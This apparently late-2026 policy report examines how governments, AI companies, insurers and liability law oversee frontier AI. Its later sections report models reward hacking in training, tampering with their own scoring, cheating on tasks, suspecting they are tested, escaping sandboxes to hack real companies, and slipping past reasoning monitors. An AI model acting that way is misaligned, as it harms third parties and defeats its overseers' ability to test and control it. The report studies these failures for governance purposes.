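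Testing a model after the US government does could delay AISI's results until newer models are out. AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra came out about 25 days after that model's release. If the US review took its full 30 days and AISI then needed another 25 to test the model and publish, the results would come 55 days after the review began. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have released about three more flagship models by then.

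The White House soon reversed the request, so American companies could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access seems to have resumed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

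It is still unclear whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework remained unpublished. AISI had done nothing to provoke the September request. It has a larger budget than CAISI and good relations with the companies, but neither helped when another government intervened.

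Britain could pass a law requiring companies to let AISI test their models, but the government seems to want an international agreement first. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

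For now, AISI has to persuade companies, which can ignore its advice. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models during and after training.

### The European Commission's untested powers

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

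The Commission does not seem to have restricted a model or fined a provider under these powers yet. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

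These incidents would be an awkward first use of the powers because they happened during testing, which some lawyers argue is covered by the Act's research exemption. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on sale in Europe but weak ones over models a company has not released, and early access matters most before release. The possibility of a fine may already be making companies more careful, but four months is too short to tell.

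### Have government labs' findings changed any releases?

The public record contains five cases in which a government restricted a model, or a company changed its product or safeguards around the time of a government test.

| Release | What happened | Did a government lab's finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI repaired two weaknesses after launch | Yes, CAISI found them |
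| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both, then added a classifier to Fable 5 | No, Amazon's report prompted the ban; CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI began with a limited preview | Unknown; the government published no finding |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic gave access only to American organisations | Apparently not; AISI had not received it |
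| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards | Possibly; OpenAI says this followed AISI's tests |

None of these cases clearly shows a company delaying or cancelling a launch because a government lab found a danger. The clearest effect was on ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. Officials made the two biggest interventions, and a private company supplied the decisive evidence for one of them.

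The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that government labs have little influence. Some may be secret, because a company that postponed a launch for two weeks after a private warning would have little reason to announce it. Repairs made before release could also matter more than a short delay.

The American cases do show that governments can delay a release when they want to. A finding is more likely to count if someone has decided in advance what would justify a delay. Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, have started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, which could help. It has four criteria:

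- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

Amazon's method would apparently have scored low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, CAISI could have given officials a score before they decided on a ban. But companies would benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so a government lab should probably help set the scale.

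### Should labs have a legal right to test?

The main argument for voluntary access is that companies are more open with a lab that can't punish them. An engineer may tell AISI about a weakness they don't fully understand, but if AISI could block the launch, the company's lawyers might want to approve every answer. A lab with that power would also attract lobbying, and ministers would care more about who ran it.

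The June ban offers some evidence against the first worry. After it, Anthropic promised the US government more cooperation than before, including earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. But a company that has just got its product back has good reason to make generous promises, and these promises don't show whether its engineers speak as freely as before.

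Voluntary arrangements don't keep politics out either. AISI had no power over any company, and the White House still interrupted its access.

A purely voluntary promise can also be very weak. In September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", to have outside auditors check their safety controls. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the results private, and the agreement mentions no penalties.

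Governments could separate the right to test from the power to block a release. American aviation works somewhat like this. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but only a separate regulator can ground an airline. Similarly, a law could entitle a lab to test every frontier model before release, with the safeguards on and off, and leave launch decisions to another body with published criteria. Companies would still have reason to fear the lab's findings, but the lab couldn't use penalties as a bargaining tool.

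Anthropic has called for governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses its reasons and companies can challenge the decision in court. Under such a system, officials would have had to produce better evidence against Fable 5 than a verbal account.

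A law like this would work best in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Britain could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company could then delay its launch there. The US government could also use export controls to stop the company from handing over the model. A firm agreement with the US government on when AISI receives each model and how much access it gets might therefore help AISI more than an act of Parliament.

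## Do safety labs inside AI companies do better?

A company's own safety team can test a model before release without anyone's permission. It can study the model from the first day of training and get it changed before customers use it. But its members work for the company whose product they may want to delay.

### What insiders can do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail what this access makes possible. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, so Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared, and changed the training tasks. An outside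 lab that found the same habit in the finished model could have reported it but could not have changed the training.

Insiders can also inspect training itself. Much of it takes place in "environments", which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than its systems could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic had also discovered that some training runs accidentally trained the model on its own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

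This is the company's own account, but it includes unflattering details. For example, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

A company can also move people quickly. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. By comparison, AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff in total. Anthropic made the move partly to protect its own property, since anyone who stole a copy of the model's weights would have the model.

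### What works against them

A company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so two companies may both release early even though both would have preferred another month of testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) calls this a race to the bottom on safety.

The companies could agree to wait, but American competition law makes that risky, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety the law allows. Felstead notes that even an unfounded fear of lawsuits can deter companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

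Competition also makes good news harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 stopped 55% fewer requests in early tests, yet Anthropic considers them no weaker than the previous model's. If that is right, customers get fewer needless refusals without any loss of safety. But a company that had loosened its safeguards to please customers would also block fewer requests. An outsider would have to attack both versions to tell which had happened.

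Companies also grade their own work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on the two models, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. He thinks Anthropic usually decides well, but that its ratings rest on "vibes" rather than on a rule fixed beforehand. He also objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the danger threshold the company had written for automated AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

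Employees who disagree with such a decision may lose money if they complain in public. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix it. But such a clause can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced.

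### What companies choose to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
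| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

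Delaney and colleagues also asked which subjects companies had a reason to study. A company gains if the research improves its reputation, helps it comply with regulations or makes its product more useful. Research on human feedback is especially good at making products more useful, which may be why it tops the table. The researchers expected companies to keep neglecting deliberately misaligned models, interactions between systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They suggested that these subjects might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

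The table is out of date. Anthropic has since trained a misaligned model on purpose, and companies now run monitors to catch their own models misbehaving, although the table showed no papers on controlling such models in 2024. The count also left out unpublished work. A company may keep a result private because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

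A later study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for risks that arise when people use AI systems, such as bad medical information, persuasion and copyright violations. After dividing the credit for jointly written papers, they counted 67 papers on these risks out of 1,527 from companies (4%) and 217 out of 3,578 from universities (6%). Only six of the company papers dealt with how models influence or manipulate people, and none covered addiction to chatbots.

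These percentages overstate the neglect. They are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16%) than universities did (12%).

Universities hardly did better on risks from AI systems in use, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because researchers outside the companies rarely see records of what people ask the models and what goes wrong. The companies that hold these records are best placed to study harm in use, but they also have the most to lose by publishing what they find. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind.

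### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the announcement, which promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date".

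The team never got close to the promised share of computing power, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI gave the team a far smaller share in its ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the share at 1–2%.

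OpenAI had never defined the promise precisely. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team that received 1% in its first year could not prove that the company had broken its promise.

Politics inside the company probably made matters worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after that, though another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, and he never returned to work.

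Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike's public statement supports their main point.

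In a December 2023 paper, the team used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. According to Kahn's source, a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and continued similar work there, so some of what the team had learned was not lost.

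OpenAI's later safety teams have also lost their leaders. Miles Brundage, who led a team working on policies to prepare the company and society for advanced AI, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal website, lists the head of a "mission alignment" team among the company's losses.

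Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. That choice is defensible and close to what Hanson would recommend. OpenAI has continued to do safety research of this kind, including the simulation study. But the team's fate shows that a public promise does little to protect a company lab when its leaders want the computers for something else. A government lab can also lose its support, as the American institute did, though a legislature at least votes on the lab's budget in public.

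### Did later Claude models behave better?

Anthropic has measured how often its models go outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. In these tests, a model can find credentials or files it isn't supposed to use. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec.

A twelvefold drop within five months is the kind of effect a safety team hopes for. But Mythos 5.2 also generated statements that it might be being tested more frequently than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

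To estimate roughly how much that suspicion could explain, suppose Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5 and misuses outside files 39% of the time when it suspects nothing, but always behaves well when it suspects a test. For an overall rate of 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios (1 − 3.1/39). Awareness affected a choice in 43% of Anthropic's behaviour tests. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in the same share of these scenarios, the rate would fall only to about 22%.

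The comparison with Opus 5.5 also suggests a real improvement. cheema reports that awareness of being tested affected that model's choices in 36% of tests, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2, yet the two models had almost the same rate in the sandbox. This is inconclusive because the 36% and 43% come from a different set of tests. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If it was equally suspicious in the weakened sandbox, suspicion alone could explain the whole drop.

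### Why do some companies' models cheat less?

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
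| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first three are among the most capable models in the world, but their rates differ tenfold. Ability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, and how each company trains its models probably matters.

But Google made both the third model and the last, so the rates don't simply measure how much each company cares about safety. Google's faster, cheaper Flash models may cheat more because they can't complete the task honestly. A company may also have trained its model on similar scenarios, or the model may recognise this kind of test. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, about eight times its rate in Gray Swan's tests.

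OpenAI's first place is also surprising given what happened to Superalignment, but a company can neglect research on systems that don't exist yet and still work hard to stop its current models cheating, because customers don't want an agent that only pretends to have fixed their software. The low rate is good evidence that OpenAI can solve a safety problem when the solution also improves its product, but much weaker evidence about problems that customers never notice.

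To measure the effect of safety work properly, a company would train the same model with and without it. Anthropic came fairly close. It further trained a model in 80 of its own environments where a model had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulated cybersecurity incidents, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. In other tests, it tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

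The same model before this training misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Since the flawed environments were the main difference between the model's two versions, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between companies. It suggests that safety staff prevent misbehaviour when they remove such environments, but it doesn't show how much they prevent in normal training, where sound environments far outnumber flawed ones. Only an AI company could have run this experiment, because nobody else has the environments.

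### Models that entered real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test records. Nine days later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

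While collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

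| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library for programmers, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
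| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

According to TechSpot, the first three incidents spanned six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. The rate must have been higher among runs that actually had internet access, but an outside lab that runs a few hundred tests could still easily see no incidents. Having so many records gives insiders an advantage, provided that somebody reads them. Anthropic had the record of the January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed what was in it.

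In July, Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

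Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring evidence that let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions or pursued aims of their own. Mythos 5 also attacked real people in AISI's tests that July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that behaviour severe.

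The investigation is a good example of what insiders can learn, but it also shows that a model can remain opaque to people with full access to it. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The company admits that its tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its staff had the weights, the training data and plenty of computing power, but they had not thought to run an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real.

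Anthropic has since added such a test. In one recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The sandbox figures suggest a much larger improvement, but they come from a different test and different models. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the original incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the situation as not real.

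### When companies pay outsiders

Companies can make up for some of these weaknesses by funding outside research. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose AI Safety Fund supports independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models. The forum's members have also agreed to share information, though Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public.

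A researcher paid by a joint fund depends less on any one company than a researcher with a single sponsor. But the six members share some interests, and none is likely to welcome a study that argues for slower releases or stricter liability. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may avoid such a study without being asked. The fund could reduce this pressure by letting outsiders choose the projects and by giving up any right to approve the results. It could do the most good by paying for work on subjects that companies have little reason to study themselves, such as those Delaney and colleagues identified.

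An outside tester's independence depends on more than money. METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic signed a broader agreement for the investigation of the hacking incidents, which gives METR's investigators at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. This lets them check much more of the company's account than an ordinary outside tester could.

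Since the incidents, Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking to cut off internet access by default, check that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. These precautions are sensible and similar to those AISI adopted, but in requesting them Anthropic sets some of the terms on which others examine its product.

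Strauss and colleagues report that universities' partnerships with companies often tightly restrict access and require the company's approval before publication. A philanthropist could replace the company's grant, but not its records of how people use a model. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers privacy-protected samples of these records and give auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements. They also think companies and researchers would need some legal protection, since records that reveal a harm could be used to sue the company that shared them.

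## Would acting after release work better?

If research in advance is unreliable, governments could instead let companies release their systems, watch what goes wrong and make developers pay for the harm. This would avoid guessing which dangers will turn out to be real, but someone would still have to work out why an opaque system caused the harm and whether its successor will do the same.

### Making developers pay

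A government can make a developer liable for accidents without knowing how to prevent them. The developer knows its system better than anyone else and can look for the cheapest precautions. For this reason, economists often prefer liability when governments understand a risk poorly. Bryan and Teodoridis lean towards liability for harms that nobody can specify in advance.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this preference makes sense. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things:

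- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do
- how likely victims are to sue
- how much each system costs to run.

AI companies usually know more about their models than governments do, which is a reason to hold them liable for harm. But a company has too little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster or might never face a lawsuit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth up to $1 billion to society. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose and victims would win half the time, it saves the developer $50 million in expected damages.

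Scherer proposed a compromise in which a government agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell uncertified ones. If a certified system hurt somebody, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had failed to take reasonable care. If the system was uncertified, the companies responsible would have to pay even if they had been careful, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

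The stricter rule avoids part of the opacity problem because the victim doesn't have to show what the developer should have foreseen. The victim still has to show that the system caused the harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies* (2020), this is generally simple, and tracing the harm to the people behind the AI is harder. But in hacking cases, even showing that the system caused the harm can be impossible. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a criminal may use AI to find a weakness and write malicious software, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

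Because AI systems keep changing, a case is also harder to prove. By the time it reaches court, the developer may have replaced the model several times and the customer may have changed its tools. Experts can rerun the events only if somebody kept the records and a copy of the exact version of the model involved.

### Would insurers demand safer systems?

Companies that fear lawsuits buy insurance, and an insurer that pays for accidents has reason to prevent them. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, for example, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick.

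Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers will do as well, because insurers have struggled with cyberattacks. Most companies kept attacks secret, so insurers had little data. They judged customers by questionnaires that missed important details, and they often didn't know which safeguards worked. Ransomware claims rose unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, so insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some lawyers supplied by insurers also discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the information was used against customers in court.

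In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that every new risk starts without a record of losses. Insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find out how it fails, which they could never do with a nuclear power station. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was correct to within an order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

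Trout also thinks even roughly set premiums can help. If premiums rise with the number of users, a company pays more as it takes more risk, even if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. AI companies could cover catastrophes by forming a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own together. Each company would then have a reason to monitor the others. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, but finished the research before joining it.

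This answers the complaint about missing data well, but it relies on testing. An insurer that attacks a model to set a premium is doing the same work as a safety lab, so a low token limit or a model that recognises the test will mislead the insurer in the same way. The insurer will also have to repeat the work when the model changes.

Most insurers have so far backed away from covering AI, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from coming policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

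A few specialist insurers do cover AI and ask customers about their precautions, but they pay out at most $25–50 million per customer. CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. Excluding AI from coverage altogether may reduce risk by discouraging companies from using AI, but it gives a careful company no advantage over a careless one.

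### The break-in that California's law missed

Courts and insurers would know more if companies had to report incidents. The European Union and California both require some reports, and events in the summer of 2026 tested their rules.

The escape that OpenAI disclosed that July happened during a test of how well its models could hack, with the usual filters off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. A paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*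 recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the break-in arguably didn't qualify. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In August, an official from the emergency office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

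Opacity makes the rule on deception especially hard to apply, because a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report the incident, although reports are meant to help people work out what happened. The EU's rules avoid this problem, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that they have others. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. This definition may leave out a computer break-in that does no physical damage. The European Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

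OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the hacking at Hugging Face. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The EU's reporting duty may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and an internal model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of events people can observe, such as an AI system attacking a computer on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. This would avoid much of the opacity problem, because people can see that a model has broken into a database without understanding its weights. Because AI systems keep changing, the institute wants officials to be able to add new kinds of incident without new legislation. It also wants developers to preserve evidence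 for five years, which would help courts.

Even when a developer has to report an incident, California requires very little detail. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The public learned far more about the Hugging Face incident from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. But that investigation was voluntary, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

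California has begun to respond. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, the Governor mentions a new law to certify independent organisations that check AI systems for safety risks, and asks officials to recommend a better definition of a reportable incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had opposed the law it now wanted to strengthen.

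*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. In that sense the law's failure was useful, because legislators now know where the definition is too narrow. But they found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to speak up, and they might have learned nothing if the companies involved had been less open.

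### Rewards for safety

Governments can also pay companies to be safer. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, modelled on the American credit that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. Customers could also get a credit, perhaps 10%, for choosing a certified AI system. Foreign developers want American customers too, so they would have a reason to seek certification.

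Arbel's other proposals include preference in government contracts, patents that let inventors of safety methods charge rivals a modest fee, and a presidential medal. These are easier to pass than penalties when politicians oppose regulation, and they don't require waiting for an accident.

Rewarding companies for safety requires somebody to decide what counts as safety. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company might earn a reward for capability alone. Arbel expects little cheating, because companies already have ample reason to spend on capability and a modest credit wouldn't justify an elaborate scheme. That may be right about deliberate fraud, but an honest company could still earn a reward for a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

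### When nobody can undo the harm

If an AI agent orders the wrong supplies, its developer can refund the customer and fix the fault. But a developer couldn't make up for the harm of a pandemic. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay, and no payment would bring back the people who died. Developers also can't recall a dangerous open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

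Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments have usually adapted to a technology after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But they argue that responding after a catastrophe may be too late if the system is misaligned and more intelligent than people.

The main argument for acting in advance is that a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a precaution, even one that often fails. This argument doesn't depend on accurate prediction, but it applies to few of the harms AI causes. Wrong prices, bad advice and most break-ins are reversible enough for courts to handle. Early rules can also do lasting damage, as America's early choice of nuclear reactors did. Research has an advantage over early rules because it rarely closes off other options, but it reduces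 risk only if somebody acts on it.

### Approval before release

A government could make sure somebody acts by requiring approval before release. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers already have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell their products. AI developers would then have to show that a model was safe, and a regulator could block its release, which AISI can't do.

Mark and Scher also consider requiring companies to get approval before they train a model. Without this requirement, a developer could lose control of a dangerous model, or a thief could steal it, before the developer applied to release it. A rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

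Approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Suppose a regulator approves every model that completes 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If people use the second model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that users can bring out new dangers after release by training a model further or giving it new tools.

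The centre therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build. This avoids relying on a test of the finished model, but officials would have even less evidence for judging the danger. Speed is another problem. Mark and Scher think Congress would need to pass a new law, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A regulator might finish studying a model only after most customers had moved on to the next one.

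A lab's mistakes do more harm when models need approval before release. If AISI wrongly finds a model dangerous today, the developer can ignore the finding. A regulator that relied on the same finding would keep a useful product off the market.

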